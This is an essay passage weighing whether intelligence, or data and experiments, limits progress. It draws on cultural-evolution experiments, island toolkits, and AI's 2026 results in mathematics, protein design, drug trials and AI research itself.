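Henrich put the argument into mathematical form in 2004. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, and β measures how much. Occasionally a learner does better than the original, and this is likelier when there are more learners. With *N* learners, the best person's skill changes in each generation by an average of

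β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α

If α is four times β, skill declines in a group of 20 and improves in a group of 100. The break-even point is about 31 people.

The formula gives less support to "social rather than smart" than one might expect, because the gain per generation rises only with the logarithm of population. Growing from 100 people to 1,000 adds 2.3β to that gain, the same as reducing the copying error α by 2.3β. Cleverer learners would presumably make fewer errors. They might also have a higher β, which Derex and Mesoudi's *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures* attributes to learners' inferences and experiments as well as to luck. Doubling β in a group of 100, with α unchanged, would improve skill as fast as growing the group to nearly 18,000. Whether population or intelligence matters more therefore depends on how strongly intelligence affects α and β, which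 Henrich's model doesn't estimate.

### Wheels, knots and paper planes

One experiment tested whether people can improve a tool without understanding it. Seventy French students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries at moving weights along a wheel's spokes to make it roll faster down a one-metre track, and saw the last two settings and speeds of the previous student in the chain. Average speed on the final try rose from 124 metres an hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, where the maximum possible was about 154. Scores on a ten-question test of how the wheel worked barely changed, from about 4.6 in the first generation to 4.5 in the fifth, and were only a little better than guessing.

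Students in another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels improved no faster. The best wheel had its weights close to the axle but slightly off balance. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both the weights' distance from the axle and their balance. Those who inherited a theory about only one of these explored that one and understood the other worse than students who had no theory.

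So tools can improve without people understanding how they work, and a partial theory can hinder improvement. But each test of the wheel gave a clear result in about half a minute, and mistakes had no consequences. Nobody worked alone for 25 tries, so the experiment can't show that a chain does better than one persistent person. It also provides little evidence about people with a correct theory, who could have calculated a nearly ideal wheel before the first try. Few of the students had such a theory, since even a background in physics or engineering didn't raise their scores. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* mentions a second study with the same set-up in which understanding sped up improvement. According to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, researchers still disagree about whether technology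 can accumulate without causal reasoning.

*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) varied how many people each participant could learn from. In the first of two experiments, beginners learned to use an image-editing tool. Over ten generations, skill rose steadily when participants could study five predecessors, but didn't improve when they could study only one. The second experiment began with experts trained to tie knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster among people with a single teacher. By the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five teachers outperformed everyone with one.

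Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found nearly the opposite with 543 Australian students who made paper planes. Among students who saw one predecessor's work, the planes flew 1.21 metres further after eight generations. Students who saw two or four predecessors' planes made no clear progress. Students who worked alone, building eight planes each, improved by 1.38 metres. The larger groups produced some better planes to copy, but people copied less accurately when they had more planes to remember.

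Derex and Mesoudi object that Fay's participants had to study every plane, whereas Henrich's model assumes that learners can choose the best one to learn from. This is a fair defence of the model. In a separate experiment, 3,450 people developed ways of sorting numbers, and complex methods survived when learners could choose whom to copy but often died out when they couldn't. However, if Fay and colleagues are right about memory, the bottleneck in their larger groups was an individual mental limit, and participants who could remember four planes as easily as one would have gained more from those groups.

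Too much contact can also limit what a group discovers. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), groups of six combined ingredients into a remedy for an imaginary virus. Each player had 72 tries. In some groups, everyone saw everyone else's results. The others were split into three pairs, and players occasionally visited other pairs in the second half. The best remedies required combining discoveries from two separate lines of work. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups completed both lines, and none of the fully connected groups did. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but they all adopted the same promising approach and on average made their best remedy by the 35th try.

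Derex and Boyd designed the task so that diversity would help, and no player could forget a discovery. They expect small isolated groups to lose skills more often outside the laboratory, so an intermediate amount of contact is probably best.

### Tasmania and the Pacific islands

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. Archaeologists believed that Tasmanians then gradually lost complex tools and warm clothing. Henrich developed his model to explain this loss. He proposed that too few people had remained in contact to maintain difficult skills.

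Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the history and the model. They accept that Tasmanians stopped making only one kind of artefact, bone points, which take little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making harder things, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, and probably gave up bone points only about 4,000 years ago, at least 6,000 years after the island became isolated. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object to the model because people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert available. In simulations where everyone copies a parent or the majority, larger populations don't become more skilled. Derex and Mesoudi reply that the effect reappears in some later models with more realistic copying.

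The strongest field evidence comes from *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010), which compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. At the extremes, Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tools, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71. Going by those two alone, a tenfold larger population goes with about twice as many kinds of tools.

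*Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) argues that neither the Tasmanian nor the Oceanic data support Henrich's model. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only two found the predicted link, and one of those was Kline and Boyd's. Four of the others found that toolkits depended only on environmental risk, which fits the hypothesis that people make more elaborate tools where a failed hunt could mean starvation. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) similarly links the number of parts in a tool to how well it needs to work, and adds that Henrich's model requires implausibly high levels of skill.

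Supporters reply that mainland groups trade and intermarry, so a group's size doesn't measure how many people share ideas. Kline and Boyd chose islands because they partly avoid this problem. Derex and Mesoudi add that risk explains why people need complex tools, while population limits what they can maintain, so both explanations may be true. These replies are reasonable, but the evidence for the hypothesis still comes largely from ten islands. If the main alternative, risk, were correct instead, that wouldn't show that cleverness was scarce either.

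### The case for individual reasoning

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual thought a larger role. He argues that humans evolved to fill a "cognitive niche", in which they survive by working out how the world behaves and sharing what they learn through language and cooperation. Muthukrishna and Henrich quote him as saying that inventions arise when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity". Pinker's *Rationality* (2021) opens with San hunters in the Kalahari, who infer an animal's species, condition and likely route from its tracks. Hunters inherit much of this skill, but every hunt is different, so they can't simply copy the last one.

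Both sides agree that sharing knowledge matters, but they disagree about where new knowledge comes from. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* holds that large leaps usually come from luck or from combining existing ideas, and rarely from reasoning about causes. Muthukrishna and Henrich list famous accidents such as penicillin, X-rays and Teflon, but they concede that nobody has systematically measured how much innovation depends on accident. They also say that the inventor needed a prepared mind to notice what had happened. In their account, even Einstein owed a good deal to exposure, since the patents he examined included devices for synchronising clocks. But exposure alone doesn't explain his discovery of relativity, because other examiners also read patents and didn't make it.

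Chimpanzees are another difficulty for the view that social contact matters more than intelligence. They live in groups and learn from each other, but they don't build up technology as humans do. This may be partly because they meet fewer others. Derex and Mesoudi report estimates that a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males in a lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer interacts with more than 300 adults of the same sex. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, the BaYaka of central Africa use 32 medicinal plants, and no single BaYaka knows them all. Chimpanzees use six of these plants. Yet hardly anyone would expect 300 chimpanzees in regular contact to develop medicine. Muthukrishna and Henrich themselves say that cumulative culture is more likely to start among good individual learners, and that accurate copying depends partly on the ability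 to understand other minds. So culture needed capable brains before it could increase what they achieved.

Theory also allows science to improve things in ways that copying does not. Some varieties of cassava contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. People in the Amazon remove it by a long routine of grating, washing and cooking, although Henrich found that they don't understand the reasons for the steps. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that this kind of copying works only while conditions stay the same. Traders took cassava to Africa without the routine, and cyanide poisoning remains a problem in some regions centuries later. A chemist can measure the cyanide after each step and learn within days which steps matter.

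Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, regard science as one of the institutions that help groups think well, so they would count the chemist's methods as culture too. That is sensible, but it means the wheel experiment, in which nobody had a good theory, is a poor guide to how fast a culture with good theories can advance.

### Many linked copies

Unlike Burke, an AI system trained on the written record starts with much of what literate societies have learned, though it would lack anything like the Yandruwandha's recipe if nobody had written it down. As Yudkowsky pointed out, one system can copy its knowledge to the next, so α is close to zero. In Henrich's formula, a group with no copying losses improves whatever its size. Thousands of copies can also exchange results directly. So even if most human intelligence lies outside the brain, as Chollet believes, that alone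 doesn't imply that AI will progress slowly. If connection and faithful copying matter most, many linked systems should progress quickly.

*Machine culture* (2023), by Henrich, Derex and others, argues that intelligent machines are changing how culture varies, spreads and is selected, and that they already contribute their own game strategies and scientific results.

AI systems could benefit more from learning quickly than from having many learners. In Henrich's formula, going from 100 learners to a million adds only 9.2β to the gain per generation. But if traditional craftspeople take 25 years to pass on a skill, and AI systems could learn, vary and test one in a day, the AI systems would go through about 9,000 generations for each human generation. Their speed advantage over modern scientists, who can read each other's results within weeks, would be much smaller.

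Variety may be harder to achieve, because identical copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. A million of them might explore little more than a few would. Derex and Boyd's results suggest dividing the systems into groups that start from different assumptions and only occasionally compare findings. This resembles Patel's proposal for avoiding Poincaré's mistake.

The groups would also have to test their ideas, so the slow experiments Kelly describes would limit them too. If each test took a month, the 9,000 generations would fall to 300, and if each took five years, to five.

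## What AI systems have and have not accelerated in science

If data and experiments are what hold science back, AI should have sped up research most in the fields that need neither. It should have helped less where each idea needs a laboratory test, and least where a test takes years. Jones's model also predicts that the gains will differ between fields. By December 2026, AI systems had done enough research for a rough comparison.

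| Field | How researchers test an idea | Typical time for one test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Check the proof | Hours by computer, months or years by hand |
| AI research | Train a model and measure what it can do | Hours to months |
| Protein design | Make the protein and see whether it binds to its target | Weeks |
| Drug development | Give the drug to patients | Years |

Comparing AI's effects across fields is an imperfect test of whether intelligence is the bottleneck. A computer can check the answers to many mathematical problems, which makes it easy to train AI systems on them, so the systems may simply be better at mathematics than at biology. Successes are therefore more informative than failures. If an AI system solves an old problem without new data or experiments, thinking was probably the scarce input. If a field hardly speeds up, it may be short of data or equipment, or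 AI may not yet be good at the kind of thinking it requires.

### Old problems in mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

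An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, and the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, doubling the number of pairs per point takes about 3 × 10²¹ times as many points, but with enough points the new arrangements beat Erdős's grid by any margin.

The problem probably stayed open for eighty years because nobody had the right idea. Noga Alon, a leading expert, believes that every mathematician in the field had worked on it. Erdős's grid relies on numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries. The theorems it needed to show that suitable systems exist go back to the 1960s, and number theorists knew them well. By the test used earlier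 for famous discoveries, this one came about sixty years after the last necessary input.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo the first. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample, which makes the conjecture false in three or more dimensions. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Verifying it only requires calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. Mathematicians could have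 done this at any time since the conjecture appeared in 1939, if they had known which map to try.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*), which makes it less likely that the earlier results were lucky hits. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the solutions to hard problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics.

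Some of the results overturned what experts believed. The mathematician David Harvey had helped to find what was then the fastest known method of multiplying two *n*-bit numbers, which takes about *n* log *n* steps. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), Harvey recalls that most people in the field thought this was the best possible. The new method replaces log *n* with log *n* to the power 1 − 2⁻¹⁸². That makes no practical difference, but Harvey calls it an enormous improvement in theory, because earlier improvements had been far smaller. If experts had stopped looking because they thought the search was hopeless, this resembles Poincaré's difficulty with relativity, and different assumptions may have helped as much as greater intelligence.

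OpenAI also beat *n* log *n* for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. The standard fast method dates from 1965. The October improvement was again tiny, but on 24 November OpenAI proved that the number of operations needed is about *n* times the square root of log *n*, for circuits in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result shows both that such a circuit exists and that no circuit of this kind can do substantially better. No amount of intelligence can get around that limit without computing the transform in some other way.

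The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis says where the zeta function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

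Few people had expected this so soon. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that, by the end of the year, anyone would solve another of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous problems that includes Riemann's.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about algebraic formulas from the late 1970s, on the same day (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). OpenAI's came a few hours later and gave a slightly weaker bound, which suggests that it wasn't a copy. When two groups solve a problem at once after nearly fifty years, something they needed has probably just become available. Neither had any new data, so the most likely candidate is better AI.

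These AI models supplied reasoning, unlike a telescope, which supplies observations. This difference answers a possible objection that the AI model is itself a new instrument, which mathematicians were waiting for as astronomers once waited for a better telescope. Computing power was certainly necessary, and a critic could call it the scarce input, but the computers were running the reasoning, not an experiment.

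Chollet's emphasis on culture holds up better. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. No mind starting from scratch could have written it. But human mathematicians had access to the same books and papers, so culture was necessary without being the bottleneck. Nobody could easily master all of it at once, and an AI system has an advantage because it escapes this burden of knowledge.

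Both Alpöge and Claude contributed ideas to the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began with a simpler setting and guided the search towards another in which two ideas might combine, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres notes that this took months of expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone.

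### Theories, examples and understanding

Mathematicians do more than solve problems that others have already stated. In September 2026 the investment firm a16z published an interview with Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. The interview's summary says that AI can combine known techniques and search enormous spaces but still struggles with intuition, building theories and finding the right questions (Li and Litt, 2026, *Daniel Litt*). But Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Litt calling the unit distance result the first by an autonomous AI that he found "exciting in itself".

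An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős by finding a counterexample. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports experts' view that a proof would have been much richer, because it would probably have needed new insights that apply elsewhere. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thinks AI's edge is that it can try every known method and keep going for longer without being overwhelmed. That advantage seems to be more about speed and persistence than depth. Still, Thomas Bloom gave a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the disproof had taught mathematicians anything about geometry, since it showed that number theory is much more relevant to such problems than they had suspected.

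The later results are harder to describe as extensions of old techniques. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career, told Aaronson that OpenAI's proof introduces a completely new and bizarre code. Maier writes that the November result on the Fourier transform uses a theory of tensor "prices", which also underlies a result on matrix multiplication. This framework settles two old problems, so it is at least a small theory. It would be more significant if mathematicians elsewhere found new uses for it.

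Work on elliptic curves shows a limit of current AI. These curves are equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and a curve's rank measures how abundant its solutions in fractions are. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have a maximum, and finding a few more record-breaking curves can't settle that. Settling it would take a new idea about all elliptic curves, which neither people nor AI have had so far.

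Understanding has also fallen behind. When Alpöge tried to turn his Lean code into an ordinary written proof, the result ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results announced on the same day by how well people had digested them. A proof about ideal fluids was readable, one about ordinary fluids was readable but needed more work, and the Riemann proof came last.

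Some mathematicians think this harms their field. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain it and credit earlier ideas, and that OpenAI did neither properly in the 719 documents it released in October. In a post that September, Tao (2026) had worried that AI might solve the Navier–Stokes problem in a way nobody could learn from. The problem is whether the equations for flowing water can break down. Engineers already simulate fluids well enough, so much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while solving it. Such an AI solution might end work on the problem before anyone developed those methods.

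Whether this slows mathematics down depends on who needs to understand the proofs. After two weeks of very hard work, Harvey had understood only a small part of the paper on multiplication, while Fable could answer detailed questions about all of it within minutes. AI systems can also build on results that people haven't absorbed. In October, OpenAI's model found a way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps. At the time, Aaronson thought that humans had understood almost none of the proofs in the release. Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026) says in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

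So human understanding limits what people can do with the new mathematics, but it doesn't seem to limit how fast AI can produce more. Waiting for people to understand the mathematics could still delay the benefits to other sciences. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some once people understood the ideas. The better Fourier transform won't change much either. Maier calculates that the saving on a million samples is at most four- or fivefold, before counting the time spent moving data, which is most of the total in practice. He expects MRI scanners to keep using the method from 1965.

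### Protein shapes, protein designs and drugs

In 2008 Kelly mocked a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours, and biology has since provided a direct test of it. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind contest about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Within two years it had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, whereas laboratories had measured fewer than 200,000 in the previous half-century.

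AlphaFold can predict in minutes, without lab work, a protein structure that could take a doctoral student years to determine. It learned from about 170,000 measured structures, which would have cost about $17 billion at a common estimate of $100,000 each. Its success can be read as evidence against Kelly, but it relied on decades of experiments, and nobody has shown that thought alone would have been enough.

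The contest suggests that by 2020 the bottleneck had moved from data to methods as data accumulated. Around a hundred other groups entered, and all of them could train their systems on the same public data, yet AlphaFold finished far ahead. More measurements would presumably have helped everyone, but AlphaFold's lead came from better methods and, to some extent, more computing power. In 1980, when laboratories had measured fewer than a hundred structures, the same methods would have had almost nothing to learn from.

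Kelly's stronger objection was that every protein in the scenario worked the first time. Biologists can't learn everything a protein will do in a living cell from its predicted shape, and designing a useful new protein is a different problem from predicting the shape of an existing one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that proteins based on a general-purpose model's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets in laboratory tests, although specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature.

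This is close to an example from Agrawal and his co-authors, in which AI raises the success rate of drug molecules from one in 1,000 to one in ten. If each design has an independent 11% chance of success, a laboratory that makes 20 has a 90% chance of at least one success. At one in 1,000, it would have to make about 2,300 for the same chance. But a laboratory that can test 2,300 proteins at once would finish just as soon with either success rate. The higher rate would save it money, but would save time only if it had previously needed several rounds.

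OpenAI's 11% success rate is lower than the 19% that Watson and colleagues reported in 2023 for RFdiffusion, an AI model built specifically to design proteins, though the targets were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's result matters more because it suggests that general reasoning can now do work that used to require a specialised model. About nine in ten of OpenAI's designs failed, and people found out which ones by making them.

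AI has also begun to suggest what to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports the case of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before they published the answer, he described the problem to an AI agent called Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, and the one it ranked first matched his team's. Google DeepMind says this would have saved the team years. It might well have, but the team would still have had to do the experiments that showed the explanation was right.

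In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. Two of Co-Scientist's picks worked in human liver cells, and neither of his did. The sample is too small to prove much. If exactly two of the five drugs work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time.

A successful test in cells or on a protein is also a long way from a treatment. Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, is one of the best-documented drugs designed with AI. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target protein and the molecule that acts on it, and had a candidate drug in about 18 months. In a trial of 71 patients, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average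 of 20. Only 18 patients received that dose, so the drug needs a larger trial.

The project took just over five years from its start to the first results of that trial. Even if AI had designed the drug instantly, the project would have gone only about 1.4 times as fast, because safety tests, recruitment and the trials themselves took most of the time.

AI could also make drugs less likely to fail, which would save more time than designing them faster. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. This was well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, 4 out of 10 succeeded, which was about average. With so few drugs, the true rate in the second phase could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. These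 results would make sense if AI has become good at designing molecules but not at knowing which parts of a disease to attack. Choosing what to attack requires clean data on human biology, which Amodei says biologists rarely have.

Biology therefore fits the bottleneck argument better than mathematics does, as the argument predicts. Google DeepMind, which has good reason to be optimistic about AI, writes that automation can't make cells grow faster and that for much of science "the lab sets the pace". More intelligence may still add a lot. Predicting 200 million protein shapes is a large gain at one stage of research, and laboratories have had only a few years to use the predictions.

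### Has AI sped up its own development?

An intelligence explosion depends on AI research, and the evidence from 2026 on whether AI is speeding up that research is mixed. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind said in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

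Amdahl's law would predict this if writing code is only part of the job. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

The two statements may be compatible. If AI research gets harder as it advances, the index might have slowed down without AI's help, so a steady trend doesn't rule out a real contribution from AI. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. If they do conflict, the October report deserves more weight, because it is based on measurements and a company that sells AI has little to gain by playing down its effects. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which implied a 1.8-fold speed-up,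 suggests that the effect may also differ between companies.

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts, and its efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. These results suggest that better thinking can partly make up for a shortage of chips.

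The results in mathematics have changed some forecasts about AI research. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was more cautious in a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

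Patel's inference is reasonable for the thinking part of research. The same general abilities that solve hard mathematical problems should help with designing algorithms, and many people in 2025 would have doubted that AI could do either at this level so soon. But testing ideas in mathematics takes very few resources, whereas an AI company can't test more of its large ideas without more chips. Williams adds that the ability to solve the Riemann hypothesis may not generalise far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that nobody knows whether the breakthrough will speed up progress in AI. Google DeepMind's October report is a reason not to assume that it will, though the company made its measurements before most of the November results.

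### More papers and slower checks

Even if AI speeds up individual scientists, it might not speed up science. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, as far as anyone can measure it, stayed constant or slowed. If progress is limited by how quickly scientists can absorb and check new work, then helping them write more papers won't speed it up. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that AI will let scientists make good predictions from bad theories, just as an astronomer with modern machine learning could have made Ptolemy's system extremely accurate without suspecting that the Earth moves.

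*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) examined more than two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Scientists who seemed to have started using AI to write then posted between a third and a little over a half more papers, depending on the field. Polished, complex writing had once been a sign of a better paper, but among the AI-assisted papers it was a sign of a worse one. Reviewers therefore have more papers to judge and can no longer rely on polished writing as a quick sign of quality.

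*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) analysed 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered about 5% fewer topics, and scientists building on the same work engaged less with one another's papers. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards subjects that already have plenty of data. If so, a shortage of data limits where AI can help, and AI may be worsening the imbalance between subjects with plenty of data and those without.

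Neither study shows that AI caused the whole difference. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, and people about to write many papers have more reason to use AI for writing. A narrower range of topics could also help for a while if the topics are the right ones, but the experiments on partly connected groups suggest that too much agreement is eventually harmful.

A more basic reply is that these studies describe the tools scientists were using at the time, not the systems Amodei has in mind. Most of the papers in Hao's collection used AI to classify images or find patterns, and Kusumegi's study concerned help with writing. A system that chose the question, designed the experiment and checked the result might have quite different effects. This is a fair point about forecasts, but the studies would be irrelevant only if later systems eased the shortage of checking as well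 as producing more papers.

AI systems have begun to accelerate mathematics. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Checking a proof takes thinking, as writing one does, so AI can speed up both.

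In laboratory science, checking an idea means doing an experiment. Google DeepMind argues that AI has made ideas much easier to produce but hardly any easier to validate, so the gap between producing and validating them is widening in most fields. Many scientists already have trouble getting enough time in the facilities they need. Automated laboratories can run more experiments, but they are expensive, suit only some fields and are still at an early stage. Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for more laboratories and for scientists' access to AI agents. It sells such agents, but its argument about testing doesn't depend on that commercial interest.

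If AI produces ten times as many hypotheses but laboratories can test only as many as before, the extra hypotheses are useful only when AI also ranks them well enough that laboratories test better ones. Co-Scientist did this for Penadés, ranking his answer first of five. Nobody has yet measured how often an AI system's first choice is right across a whole field. That rate would be a much better guide to the system's effect on science than the number of ideas it produces.
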